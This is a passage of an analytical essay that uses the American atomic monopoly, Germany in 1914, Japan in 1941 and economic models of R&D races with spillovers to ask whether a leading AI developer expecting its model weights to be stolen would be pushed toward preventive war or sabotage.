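American officials knew that the Soviet Union was trying to steal atomic secrets, and by early 1946 they had good reason to doubt that those secrets were safe. The FBI and the project's security staff discovered Soviet approaches to physicists at Berkeley in February 1943, and in 1944 they dismissed several employees in Chicago suspected of passing on information. In late 1945 Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected with papers that exposed a spy ring. His evidence led to the arrest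 of Alan Nunn May early in 1946, which newspapers covered widely.

Soviet spying did not lead American forecasters to predict an earlier Soviet bomb. Gordin finds that none of the forecasts explicitly took spying into account, and that Groves, who knew the most about it, seems not to have considered it at all. The CIA's analysts considered it but dismissed it, because they believed that the shortage of good ore cancelled out whatever the Soviets had learned from spies or captured German scientists. According to Steury, in July 1950, six months after Fuchs had confessed, they were still denying that espionage had helped the Soviets.

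The analysts had a point, since the Soviet Union still had to mine uranium whatever secrets it stole. Their most probable date for the first Soviet test was nearly four years too late, and spying accounts for only one or two of those years. If the CIA had known everything Fuchs passed on and taken two years off its forecast, it would still have predicted a test in mid-1951.

So most American leaders expected to lose the monopoly, but only after years of Soviet work and at a date they could not predict. As far as these records show, none of them acted on a belief that theft would end it within months. The episode is therefore good evidence about how a leader behaves when it expects a slow and uncertain decline, but much weaker evidence about an AI leader that expects its lead to be stolen within months.

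Soviet leaders had a better idea of the timetable than the Americans did, and used it to confuse them. In November 1947 the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, hinted that the atomic bomb had long since stopped being a secret. After the test, his government kept quiet. Gordin thinks both were meant to prevent an American attack, the hint before the Soviet Union had a bomb and the silence while it had very few. Bas and Coe add that the spying itself was a reason for secrecy. If the Americans did not know about it, they would expect the Soviet bomb later than it would arrive, and the Soviets gained from that mistake.

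### What the United States did with its lead

The monopoly brought the Americans less in negotiations than they had hoped. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin turned a small research effort into a crash programme. At a meeting of foreign ministers in London in September 1945, the Soviets were more stubborn than before. The bomb made Stalin more cautious about war but also less willing to compromise. Holloway explains in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* that Stalin feared looking weak because it would invite more pressure.

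The Baruch Plan, which the financier Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in June 1946, was the most ambitious attempt to trade the lead for a settlement. Under the plan, an international authority would control the world's uranium and its dangerous nuclear plants, and would send inspectors everywhere. No great power could veto the punishment of a country that broke the rules. The United States would give up its bombs, but only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first and the controls set up later, and the negotiations failed.

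Neither side trusted the other to carry out the second half of the bargain. The American plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory and abandon its own project while the United States still had bombs, and the Soviet plan required the United States to disarm first and hope that inspections would follow. The theft probably made agreement harder, since a government that already had the design had less reason to make concessions for a share in atomic energy. The lead Baruch offered to give up was worth less than he thought. Stalin might have refused anyway, because he had wanted his own bomb since Hiroshima.

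Truman never made an explicit nuclear threat against the Soviet Union. He came closest during the Berlin crisis of 1948, when Soviet forces blocked the land routes to the western half of the city. In July he sent B-29s, the type of bomber used on Hiroshima, to Europe. They were meant to suggest that America might use atomic bombs, though these particular planes could not carry any. In September he endorsed a policy paper, NSC 30, which required the armed forces to be ready to use atomic weapons in a war.

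Holloway argues that the bomb gave the Americans the confidence to promise to defend Western Europe, which they did in the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949. This alliance was the lasting gain from the monopoly and outlived it by decades. It is an example of exploiting a lead without attacking anyone, although Stalin probably saw it as a threat.

### The calls for preventive war

In June 1946 Truman wrote a note to himself about building up a supply of atomic bombs: "drop one on Stalin, put the United Nations to work". He was venting, but others made the argument seriously. Groves wrote in January 1946 that a realistic America would destroy the nuclear plants of any unfriendly country before it became a threat. In the following years, the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the West should press the Soviet Union to accept international control and be ready for war if it refused. The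 mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on the bomb, also favoured an early attack.

The historian Gentile finds that the idea of preventive war also became widespread among military planners, but that leaders were often cryptic about it because Americans believed their country should never strike first. Most people who discussed preventive war in public also did not know how large the American arsenal was. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) quotes a 1949 speech in which Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that governed atomic energy, complained that only a few officials knew whether the country had five bombs or five hundred.

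For most of the period the number was closer to five. The table gives a count by the US Department of Energy and a higher one from *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, by the political scientist Gartner.

| Year | Bombs, Department of Energy | Bombs, Gartner |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 |

Even these numbers overstate the usable arsenal. In the spring of 1947 the country probably had the parts for seven bombs, and none was fully assembled. Few aircraft could carry them. Military Wiki lists 46 specially modified B-29s and a further 19, some of them for tests and training. In September 1945 air force planners asked Groves for at least 123 bombs and ideally 466, according to Restricted Data, a blog on the history of nuclear secrecy. By the official count, America did not have 123 until 1949.

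Public calls for war grew louder after the monopoly ended. In August 1950, two months into the Korean War, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said in a speech that America should be willing to start a war to compel peace. The government disowned the speech. A few days later the air force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites within a week if given the order.

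By then the government had considered going to war and rejected it. After the Soviet test, Truman ordered a review of American strategy, which reached him in April 1950 as NSC 68. According to Holloway, it predicted that by 1954 or 1955 Soviet forces could hit America with atomic bombs without warning. NSC 68 compared carrying on as before, withdrawing from the world, going to war, and rearming quickly, and it recommended rearming.

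NSC 68 rejected preventive war for both practical and moral reasons. An atomic attack would do great damage but would probably not make the Soviet Union surrender, and it would not stop Soviet troops from overrunning much of Europe and Asia. Many Americans would find an unprovoked attack repugnant. Even after a victory, the United States would still have to build a tolerable world. NSC 68 did allow for pre-emption, meaning a first strike if a Soviet attack was already on its way.

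### Why the United States held back

Historians disagree about which restraint mattered most. The case for a shortage of bombs is easy to make for 1946 and 1947, when a war would have used up the arsenal in days. But Bas and Coe, following the political scientists George Quester and Scott Silverstone, point out that the United States needed only two years to rearm once it started in 1950. It could have built more bombs just as quickly from 1946 to 1948. The shortage explains why there was no attack in a given month, but why the government let the shortage continue still needs explaining.

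Their own explanation, which follows from their bargaining model, is that American leaders thought they had time. Official forecasts put the risk of a Soviet bomb in the coming year close to zero until 1950 or later, so there was no need to fight a war, or even prepare for one, that early. This fits the timing of the rearmament well but the bomb programme less well, since by the official count the stockpile grew thirteenfold between 1947 and 1949, too soon for the Soviet test to have caused most of the growth.

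The bigger difficulty is that the United States did not attack after September 1949, when it knew it had been wrong about when the Soviets would get the bomb and still had an enormous advantage. Bas and Coe treat the discovery of the Soviet test as the moment when the balance of power shifted, because in their account the Soviets had put off testing until they had material for more bombs. But Holloway, using Soviet records, finds that the Soviets had enough plutonium for a second bomb only on 1 November 1949, and for a third only on 28 December. The United States had at least 170 bombs. If belief in a long monopoly had been the main thing holding it back, one would expect it to have attacked then, but it decided instead to rearm and develop the hydrogen bomb.

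One reply to this is that the Americans did not know exactly how few bombs the Soviet Union had. Another is that they were unprepared for a big war because they had expected to have until 1953, so their opportunity was ending by the time they could have been ready. The second reply seems partly right. A state that is confident of a long lead sees no hurry to prepare, which can prevent an attack even after that confidence has gone.

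The Soviet army is a better explanation because it was a threat throughout the monopoly. In May 1949 a committee of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, reported that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. The war plan the Joint Chiefs approved that December assumed that Soviet troops would take Western Europe despite the bombing, and that the Allies would have to fight their way back from Britain and North Africa. Holloway finds that Soviet planners in 1950 imagined much the same war. A few hundred more bombs would have made it more destructive, but it would still have been long. The allies America had just promised to defend would have suffered most of the harm.

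The moral objection is harder to weigh. Truman always defended the bombing of Hiroshima but did not want to use the weapon again. Officials who called openly for preventive war lost their posts or were disowned by the government. But the plan would not have worked anyway, so it may not have tested officials' principles much. If the air force had been able to promise a quick and easy victory, more of them might have found the moral argument less persuasive. The moral objection probably did raise the standard that a plan for preventive war had to meet.

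There was also less fear of a Soviet attack than the calls for war suggest. CIA analysts consistently told the government in these years that the Soviet Union was unlikely to attack the West, even when its moves looked threatening, and Steury thinks they were right. A state has less to gain from starting a war if it expects its rival to grow stronger but not to attack.

### Which restraints would hold for an AI leader

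Unlike the Americans before 1949, an AI leader that expects theft within months does not believe it has a long monopoly. It has strong reason to prepare early, so it would not be caught unready as they were. This makes it more dangerous than Truman's America, though perhaps not by much. In April 1950, American leaders were officially warned that their advantage would run out in four or five years, and they still chose to rearm rather than attack, because attacking looked likely to lead to a bad war.

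The shortage of bombs has only a partial equivalent in AI. A company can run many copies of a model as soon as the model is trained, but missile defences and drone fleets need factories, which take years to build. A cyberattack needs much less hardware, so a shortage of equipment would do little to prevent one.

In 1949 the Soviet Union could punish an American attack by occupying Europe, but it could hardly reach America. China's nuclear missiles can reach America today, which gives an American AI leader a better reason to hold back than Truman had. That reason disappears if the leader believes, even wrongly, that its model can find or stop all the missiles.

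Moral objections should still count against a war that would kill millions, but they would count for much less against sabotage that shuts down a data centre and kills nobody. Truman did not have the option of such limited sabotage, because American intelligence did not know enough about the Soviet programme to hit it precisely. In practice, he had to choose between a world war and waiting. An AI leader might be able to use sabotage, because large data centres are hard to hide. The restraints of the 1940s are least likely to prevent this kind of attack, which could still lead to a larger war if the rival retaliated.

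An AI leader might also stay calm because, like the CIA, it believes the thief lacks something essential, in this case chips rather than uranium. That belief may well be correct. But the CIA kept its estimate of Soviet ore for two years after the calcium shipments had given it good reason for doubt. A leader that made the same mistake about chips would feel little pressure to use its lead while the lead was disappearing, and might feel a great deal when it found out.

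## Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941

The United States had years of warning that its atomic advantage would end, and it never attacked. Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941 are the usual examples of states that did attack. Leaders in both countries thought their chances in a war would never be as good again and would be gone in two or three years at most. Both countries then fought enemies who were stronger in the long run, and lost. An AI leader that expects theft has only months, so it matters how far the expected decline explains the German and Japanese attacks.

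### How windows cause war

As Fearon argued, a rising state may be unable to buy peace with promises. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera, in *Causes of War* (1999), adds that a closing window damages diplomacy in other ways too. He lists seven effects of windows:

- The declining state may attack while it can still win, which is preventive war.
- It may also take more risks in diplomacy. A war it does not want seems less terrible when peace means decline. Some officials even welcome a crisis as a test, reasoning that a rival who fights now would have fought later anyway.
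- It cannot trust the rising state's promises, which is the commitment problem again.
- Both sides come to expect war. The rising state fears a preventive attack and may strike first to avoid it.
- The rising state hides its grievances and ambitions until it is strong, so nobody can settle them. Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, boasted in 1940 that Germany had got through its years of weakness by keeping its opponents guessing.
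- Governments hurry negotiations or break them off, and miss solutions they would have found with more time. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, most American policymakers favoured an air strike for the first three days. The idea of a naval quarantine took shape on the fourth.
- Even if the shift passes peacefully, the risen state may demand privileges to match its new power, and the other may refuse.

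### Germany and the Russian army of 1917

Germany expected to fight France and Russia together. It planned to defeat France while Russia was still assembling its army, and then turn east. The plan relied on Germany mobilising about a month faster than Russia. But Russia had begun an armaments programme that it was due to complete in 1917, and German leaders feared that they could not win a war after that.

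Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, said on 1 June 1914 that Germany was ready and that the sooner war came, the better. Four weeks later, the murder of the Austrian archduke Franz Ferdinand set off the crisis. In July, according to Saxony's military representative in Berlin, Moltke said that "we shall never hit it again so well as we do now", because France and Russia had not finished expanding their armies.

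The Russian programme also influenced the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, but he was more cautious than Moltke, who saw it as a reason to fight. On 6 July Bethmann said that if war had to come, it was "better now than in one or two years' time". Van Evera thinks Bethmann considered the window too small to justify starting a war with the great powers, but large enough to justify risking one so that Austria could crush Serbia.

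Early in 1918, Bethmann said of the war, "Lord yes, in a certain sense it was a preventive war". By then he had good reason to describe it that way, since a preventive war is easier to defend than a failed gamble or a war of conquest. His statements from July 1914 are better evidence of his motives.

The crisis moved fast. Austria sent Serbia an ultimatum on 23 July, Russia secretly began to prepare its army on the 25th and ordered full mobilisation on the 30th, and Germany declared war on 1 August. The German plan required a surprise attack on the Belgian fortresses at Liège within days of mobilising. The army kept this secret even from Germany's leading civilians. The Russians did not know about it either, so they did not realise that German mobilisation would mean war. On 30 July Moltke argued that if Germany kept talking and the talks failed, it would enter the war in the worst possible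 conditions. That night Bethmann gave up his late attempt to restrain Austria, although the powers were still discussing a proposal for Austrian troops to halt at Belgrade.

This haste came mainly from the belief that whichever side mobilised or attacked first would have a large advantage, which is closer to first-strike instability than to window pressure. The Russian programme cannot explain the haste, because a danger three years away does not force anyone to decide within nine days. The programme better explains why German leaders had accepted such a dangerous crisis.

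Scholars disagree about how much Russia's military programme mattered to Germany's decision for war in 1914. Fritz Fischer, the German historian who reopened the debate in the 1960s, argued that Germany's leaders wanted a war of expansion. If he is right, the Russian programme influenced when they went to war more than whether they did. Dale Copeland, a political scientist, argued in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that fear of Russia's long-term growth was the main cause, and that German leaders manoeuvred for a war that Russia would appear to have started. Jack Levy, who wrote an early study of preventive war in 1987, treats the preventive motive as one important cause among several. He has argued that German leaders would have preferred a local war in which Austria beat Serbia and everyone else stayed out.

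Many diplomatic historians have been more sceptical than any of these three. According to the historian Marc Trachtenberg, whom Van Evera cites, they generally thought the wish to strike before the military balance worsened played a marginal role at best. One fact in their favour is that Moltke had already told the Kaiser in December 1912 that war was unavoidable and that the sooner it came, the better. Fischer treated that meeting as important evidence of planning, but it also shows that the head of the army could argue for an early war and not get one. In 1914 there was also a crisis in the Balkans, and Germany's ally was determined to act.

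### Japan's oil and ships

The evidence that a window mattered is much stronger for Japan, because its leaders discussed little else and put numbers and dates on it.

Japan had been fighting in China since 1937, and in 1940 it moved into French Indochina. In July 1941 the United States, Britain and the Netherlands froze Japanese assets, hoping to make Japan back down, according to RANE's *Remembering Pearl Harbor* (2014). President Roosevelt stopped oil exports to Japan on 1 August, as Nakagawa notes. Japan imported 88 per cent of its oil, and its stocks would last two years at most. In October Admiral Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, complained that the navy was using 400 tons of oil an hour. At that rate, a year's delay would use up about 3.5 million tons.

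Japan was also about to lose its relative strength at sea. It had begun a large naval build-up in 1937, and the United States responded in earnest only after the fall of France in 1940. For a short time, the Japanese navy was therefore unusually strong relative to the American navy. The Japanese navy's forecasts appear in *Estimate of the Situation Prior to Outbreak of War*, the first chapter of *Political Strategy Prior to Outbreak of War, Part V*, a history that Army Forces Far East, an American army headquarters, prepared after the war.

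| Year | Japanese fleet as a share of the American fleet | New Japanese navy planes | New American planes, army and navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1941 | 70 to 75% | – | – |
| 1942 | – | 4,000 | 47,900 |
| 1943 | about 50% at best | 8,000 | 85,000 |
| 1944 | 30% or less | 12,000 | over 100,000 |

Japanese planners believed they needed a fleet at least half the size of the American one to have a chance of winning. By that standard, Japan would lose its chance some time after 1943, because the United States had more than 1.9 million tons of warships under construction or planned and Japan had less than 320,000.

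Other changes brought the deadline even closer. General Sugiyama, the army's chief of staff, told the Emperor's conference on 5 November that the enemy garrison in Malaya was already about eight times as large as before the war in Europe. He warned that from spring Japan might also have to fight the Soviet Union in the north, and he wanted to attack in early December.

These deadlines cut the diplomacy short. On 6 September the leadership decided to keep negotiating with the United States while preparing for war by the end of October, according to *Data commentary* from JACAR, a Japanese historical archive. On 12 October the prime minister, Fumimaro Konoe, and his foreign minister suggested ways to reach a settlement, including withdrawing troops from China. JACAR records that Hideki Tojo, the war minister, strongly opposed this. Three days later Konoe still thought a compromise was possible,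 but Tojo objected that it would take too long to arrange. Tojo replaced Konoe as prime minister that week. On 23 October Sugiyama said that the leadership could not spare four or five days for further study, and on 5 November he set a deadline of midnight on the 30th for diplomacy.

Van Evera finds that the top policy group never seriously discussed whether Japan could win. But its members did voice doubts. On 1 November the navy minister told them that he could not be confident of victory if the war went into a third year. Nagano said three days later that Japan had no sure way to defeat its enemies. The leaders chose war anyway because waiting looked worse. A government can therefore act on a window of opportunity even when it has little confidence in its attack, so an AI leader's doubts about its own model may not keep it from using the model.

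Japan's case for war rested on beliefs about American intentions as well as on the figures for oil and ships. Nagano thought there was an even chance that the United States would attack later, and the army's vice-chief of staff thought war was unavoidable. The finance minister and the new foreign minister disagreed, so they opposed going to war. Tojo thought even a signed agreement would only give the Americans time to grow stronger before they attacked.

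It is also odd that Japan, whose economy was far smaller than America's, was the one to attack. In theories of preventive war, the leading power usually attacks a weaker one that is catching up, as Bonfatti and O'Rourke (2014) point out in *Growth, Import Dependence and War*. They explain Japan's attack with a model in which the weaker country needs more and more imported raw materials, which the stronger one can cut off. The weaker country may then lose military strength even while its economy grows quickly, and so have a reason to attack now. They do not claim that this alone explains the war, since racial prejudice, honour and overconfidence also mattered.

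The closest parallel to Japan in AI is a rival that cannot buy advanced chips and expects to fall further behind. Japan could hope to solve its oil shortage by seizing the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies, but an AI leader that attacks a suspected thief gains nothing comparable and probably doesn't stop the copying.

### Which of the seven effects appear

| Effect | Germany, 1914 | Japan, 1941 |
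|---|---|---|
| Preventive attack | Moltke argued for one; how much this mattered is disputed | The main argument for war |
| Risky diplomacy | Backed Austria despite the risk of a wider war | Treated an American refusal of its terms as proof of hostile aims |
| Distrust of promises | Little direct evidence | Tojo expected the United States to break any agreement |
| Expectation of war | Russia mobilised partly because it expected a German attack | Planners thought war with the United States historically inevitable |
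| Rising state hides its aims | Little evidence | Little evidence |
| Haste | Very strong, but mostly from the wish to move first | Very strong, with set deadlines |
| Demands after the shift | Germany had wanted a larger empire to match its growth | Did not arise, since Japan attacked before the shift |

In both cases, the attacker kept most of the secrets. Germany hid its plan for Liège and Japan hid its plan for Pearl Harbor because both needed surprise, but the growth of the Russian army and the American navy was no secret. A state that steals model weights would conceal what makes it stronger, and the German and Japanese cases are least useful for judging the effect of that concealment. Goebbels's boast is more relevant, because in the early 1930s Hitler hid his plans behind speeches about peace, and Britain and France delayed their own rearmament. On that evidence, concealment by the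 rising side makes a preventive attack less likely and a later, worse war more likely.

### Power shifts without war

By 1900 the American economy had outgrown Britain's, and Britain did not fight to prevent it. Britain accepted arbitration in a dispute over Venezuela's border, gave up its treaty right to share control of a Central American canal, and soon found allies elsewhere. Van Evera allows for cases like this, since he expects windows to be less dangerous when the two states have few serious quarrels or the declining state can find new allies.

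Britain's restraint is only weak evidence about AI, though, because the shift took decades. Each concession was small, and Britain never faced a year in which it had to act or lose its chance. Britain also had to worry about Germany.

The United States had a shorter window in the early 1950s. After the Korean War began, it raised defence spending from $13.1 billion in 1950 to $46.6 billion in 1954. This gave it a large lead over the Soviet Union, but it expected the lead to be temporary. American policy became tougher as the lead grew. In 1950 and 1951 the United States planned only a mild response to a Soviet attack on Berlin, but from 1952 it planned to go to war. In a September 1953 message to his secretary of state, President Eisenhower wondered whether duty to future generations required starting a war at the best moment.

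Eisenhower didn't start a preventive war against the Soviet Union, and Van Evera counts this as a failed prediction of his theory. He explains that war looked likely to bring heavy losses, the allies would have disapproved, and Soviet policy had softened after Stalin's death. American leaders also expected the Soviets to catch up with the United States but not overtake it.

Bethmann's generals expected to lose any war fought after 1917, and Tojo feared that Japan would become a third-class nation. But an AI leader whose weights are stolen should normally expect to face an equal. That puts it closer to Eisenhower's position than to Tojo's, unless it also fears sabotage or thinks the thief would improve the model faster.

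### Counting wars

In 1995 the political scientist Dan Reiter counted 67 wars since 1815 and found that only three were pre-emptive: the First World War, the Chinese-American war in Korea, and the Six-Day War. He concluded that such wars almost never happen. Van Evera disputes some of his classifications and thinks that three major wars in 180 years are enough to worry about. Reiter also argues that the wish to pre-empt was never enough on its own to cause a war, to which Van Evera objects that hardly any war has a single cause.

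Reiter's figure is reassuring about first-strike instability but provides little evidence about window pressure, since he did not count preventive wars, and Pearl Harbor is not on his list. Van Evera points out that the two dangers also need different remedies. Better warning of an attack reduces the danger of pre-emption but does not help a state that fears being weaker in two years.

Estimates of how often wars are preventive vary widely. Van Evera thinks windows, or false beliefs in them, arguably contributed to nine major wars since 1756. The historian A. J. P. Taylor wrote that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. A definition that broad hardly distinguishes one war from another, because almost any government that attacks can say that waiting would have made things worse.

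A deeper problem with all these counts is that they start from wars. To know how dangerous windows are, one also needs to know how many closed without war. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there have been 100 windows, and that in 60 of them a senior official argued for attacking before it was too late. Five of those 60 ended in war. In the other 55, the official lost the argument or the government found an alternative to war. A historian who studies only the wars will find the argument in all five and may conclude that it usually leads to war.

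Van Evera recognises that the best test would compare states and periods with large windows to those with small ones, but he did not attempt it because collecting the data would take a massive effort. Instead, he tested whether governments became more hurried, suspicious and aggressive as windows opened in Japan in 1940–41, Germany from 1933 to 1945, and the United States from 1950 to 1954. He finds that they did, and the American case is valuable because it did not end in war. But he chose the three cases partly for their large windows, so they cannot show how often such windows lead to war. Organski and Kugler suggest that rising states are more likely than declining ones to start wars during power shifts, which is the opposite of what a simple window theory predicts.

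The records of the wars can also mislead, because an official may talk about a closing window to persuade others, whatever his own reasons are. In 1939 Hitler told his generals that Germany's favourable position would not last two or three more years. Van Evera thinks he relied on such arguments to win over men who might otherwise have plotted against him.

Selection can also make windows look less dangerous than they are. If Debs and Monteiro are right that the threat of attack deters some states from seeking new weapons, the shifts most likely to cause war may never begin, and so will be missing from any list of windows. Nobody can therefore say with confidence what share of windows lead to war, but the peaceful cases are enough to disprove a general rule that declining states attack.

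Governments are also bad at judging windows. In his lecture notes *Military Power and the Causes of War*, Van Evera calls them "common in perception, rare in reality". He thinks Germany had no window in 1914, and that Japan's in 1941 was real but too small to make war worthwhile. An AI leader could make either mistake about a model that few people outside the company have used.

### A window without a date

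German planners knew when the Russian programme would end, and Japanese planners could estimate when their oil would run out. A government that fears theft doesn't know when it will happen, and may not know whether it already has. Uncertainty about when a theft will happen affects the pressure differently from uncertainty about whether it already has.

Whether the leader attacks now can depend on whether it knows when it will lose its lead. In the bargaining model's invented figures, war now is worth 8 to the leader. If the leader knows that the rival will reach parity in exactly four years, it does best to stay at peace for three years and attack at the start of the fourth, which is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 × 8, or about 8.5. If four years is only the average, because there is a one in four chance of theft every year, waiting a year and then attacking if nothing has happened is worth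 1 + 0.9 × (0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 8) = 7.75. That is less than 8, so the leader attacks immediately.

If the lead lasts ten years on average, the result is reversed. A leader that knows when its lead will end still attacks in its last year of superiority, but a leader with a one in ten chance of losing its lead each year never attacks, because peace is worth 8.1 to it and it never knows which year will be the last.

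An unknown date therefore takes away both the safe period and the deadline. This reduces the pressure to act on a leader that thinks theft is a distant risk and increases it on one that thinks theft is close. With these figures, the dividing line is an average wait of nine years, so a leader that expects theft within months is far on the dangerous side. If it knew that the theft would come in July, it could spend the spring negotiating, as Japan did until its deadline, but without a known date it has no safe month in which to negotiate. The date makes no difference if theft would shift power by less than the two sides together would lose by going to war.

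The possibility that the theft has already happened weakens the case for attacking. In the same model, if the rival already has parity, attacking is worth 4 and peace is worth 6. If the rival does not yet have parity but is certain to reach it within a year, attacking is worth 8 and peace is worth 6.4. If s is the probability that the rival already has parity, attacking is worth 8 − 4s and peace is worth 6.4 − 0.4s, so attacking is better only if s is below about 0.44.

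Suppose the leader finishes its model in January, the chance of theft is one in six each month, and a thief needs three months to make full use of the copy. The chance that the rival has caught up passes 0.44 in July. From then on the leader has less reason to attack, even if it has seen no sign of a theft. The pressure is strongest just after the model is finished, then fades until a better model renews it.

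These calculations leave out the difficulty of persuading a government. An essay from the Carnegie Council, an American ethics institute, calls preventive war almost always a bad choice, because leaders can almost never be certain enough that a later war is inevitable. Japan's chiefs of staff had figures for oil, ships and planes, and two ministers still doubted that a later war was inevitable. Someone who wants to attack because of a theft that nobody has detected, and that may not happen this year, has much less evidence. The difficulty of persuading a government probably reduces the pressure to start a full-scale war by more than the unknown date of the theft adds to it. But a few officials can approve a secret cyberattack on a rival's data centres on much weaker evidence.

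## Firms that expect to be copied: the economics of races with spillovers

Companies often have to plan for being copied, because most successful products attract imitators, whereas governments have seldom had to decide what to do with a technology that a rival was about to steal. Economists have studied how the prospect of copying changes what companies spend on research and, less thoroughly, what they do with a lead before it ends. Their work bears on the two claims that expected theft makes a lead less worth racing for and that it makes the leader hurry.

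### What an inventor keeps

Appropriability is the share of an invention's value that its inventor keeps. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, explained why inventors usually keep much less than the full value. An invention is information, which may cost a lot to produce but costs very little to pass on. An inventor who sells it creates a competitor, because the buyer can resell it. Even an inventor who only uses it gives some of it away, because using an idea reveals part of it and employees take what they know to other companies.

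Patents solve only part of the problem. In Arrow's example, someone discovers after long tests that a certain metal resists heat, which prompts another inventor to test related metals. The second inventor is using the first one's information, but no workable patent law could make everyone in such a chain pay for it. Arrow concluded that private companies will do less research than is best for society, and that the shortfall will be largest in basic research.

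Companies still do a great deal of research. Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* describes a study of 17 industrial innovations in which the median rate of return was 56 per cent for society and 25 per cent for the innovating company. Two later studies, each of 20 innovations, found gaps at least as wide. Much of the value went to customers and competitors, but 25 per cent is a good return even for a risky investment, so a lead can still be worth winning.

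### Racing for a prize

*Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) set out the basic model of a patent race. Several identical companies try to make the same invention. Each makes one payment at the start, and a larger payment gives it a higher chance of finishing in any given month. The first to finish gets the whole prize. A company's chance of winning is its rate of progress divided by the sum of all the companies' rates.

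Each company in the race spends on research until another dollar would add less than a dollar to its expected winnings, so a larger prize for coming first means more research. The companies also spend more than they would if they decided together, because each spends partly to improve its chance of beating the others. When more companies enter, each spends less because its chance of winning has fallen, but the invention still arrives sooner since more companies are trying.

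Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, reversed one of these results by assuming that companies also pay running costs until somebody wins. A new rival still lowers each company's expected winnings, but it also lowers expected costs because the race will end sooner, and each company spends more. AI developers have both kinds of cost, since they build data centres in advance and pay for electricity and staff every month, so economic theory does not settle whether an extra competitor would make each of them try harder.

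Neither model allows for copying. *A Dynamic Game of R and D* (Reinganum, 1982) added a reward for the loser, who can imitate the winner immediately and at no cost. A larger prize for the winner speeds up everyone's research, and a larger reward for the imitator slows it down.

A simplified race with invented numbers shows how strong the effect can be. Two companies compete for a prize worth 100, and both discount the future at 10 per cent a year. Each company chooses its chance of success per year, h, and must spend 50h² a year until one of them succeeds.

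| What the loser gets by copying | Each company's rate of progress | Average time to the invention |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 a year | 9 months |
| 50 | 0.42 a year | 14 months |
| 100 | 0.23 a year | 26 months |

In the last row, the loser does exactly as well as the winner, and the companies still do research. Reinganum found the same in her model. A company that waits to copy its rival may wait a long time, or forever, because the rival may not succeed. Easy copying slows the race but doesn't end it, as long as both sides want the invention to exist.

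### What spillovers do to research

In Reinganum's model, no knowledge leaks until a company has won the race, but in most industries it leaks continuously. Economists call knowledge that reaches a competitor without payment a spillover. Michael Spence pointed out in *Cost Reduction, Competition, and Industry Performance* (1984) that spillovers weaken each company's incentive to do research but also make research more productive for the industry as a whole, because one company's discovery lowers the others' costs.

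d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, put both effects into a model of two companies that sell the same product. The companies first decide how much research to do, and then how much to produce. Research makes the product cheaper to manufacture, and some of the saving leaks to the competitor. If each company looks after its own profit, each does this much research:

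x = (a − A)(2 − s) / (4.5bg − (2 − s)(1 + s))

The symbols have the following meanings:

- x is a company's research, measured by how much it lowers the company's own cost of making one unit.
- a is the price at which customers would stop buying altogether.
- A is the cost of making one unit before any research, so a − A shows how much room there is for profit.
- b is how far the price falls when the two companies together sell one more unit.
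- g shows how expensive research is. Lowering the unit cost by x costs gx²/2, so each further reduction costs more than the last.
- s is the spillover, the fraction of one company's cost reduction that the other gets free. It runs from 0, when nothing leaks, to 1, when everything does.

The table uses a − A = 10, b = 1 and g = 2. The last column shows what happens if the companies agree on how much research to do and then compete for customers as before.

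| Spillover s | Research by each company | Total fall in each company's unit cost | Profit of each company | Research by each if they decide jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.86 | 2.86 | 10.2 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 2.22 | 3.33 | 14.8 | 2.22 |
| 1 | 1.43 | 2.86 | 16.3 | 4.00 |

Research falls by half as the spillover rises from 0, where nothing leaks, to 1, where everything does. With no spillover, a company that lowers its unit cost by 1 sells two thirds of a unit more, and its competitor, which it can now undercut, sells a third of a unit less. With full spillover, both companies sell a third of a unit more, so the company gains less from its own research and takes no customers from its competitor.

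With complete copying, each company does half as much research but benefits from the other's research, so costs fall as far as they did without copying. Profits rise by 60 per cent because the companies have stopped spending money to undercut each other. This supports the claim that expected theft calms a race, because both racers can be better off when neither can keep a secret. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about AI companies that publish their findings immediately.

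The last column shows, however, that when copying is complete, companies that decide jointly do almost three times as much research as companies that decide alone, because each gets something back for research that benefits the other. Copying therefore calms the race partly because companies free-ride on each other's research, and an agreement to share the costs and results would end that effect.

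The model also assumes that each company learns as much from the other as it gives away, but theft of model weights might go mostly in one direction. d'Aspremont and Jacquemin do not consider that case, but it can be worked out from their assumptions. Suppose everything leaks from one company and nothing leaks back. With the same numbers, the victim's research falls from 2.86 to 0.71, and the thief's rises from 2.86 to 4.29. The stolen savings let the thief sell more units, which makes further reductions in its unit cost more valuable. Together the two companies do 5.0 of research, slightly less than the 5.7 if nothing leaked.

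One-way theft therefore discourages the victim from doing research but doesn't lead the thief to do less. This result depends on the thief being able to add its own discoveries to the stolen ones. If its researchers would only have rediscovered what it stole, theft makes some of their work redundant, and the thief does less research.

How much research leaks also depends on its type. In a correction to their article, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) suggested that general research leaks more than work on a specific application, and that copying is easier when the product is standardised. A government that expects its general-purpose model to be stolen might therefore put more effort into applying it to its own systems, such as radar or the power grid, because a thief could use less of that work.

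### How quickly rivals copy

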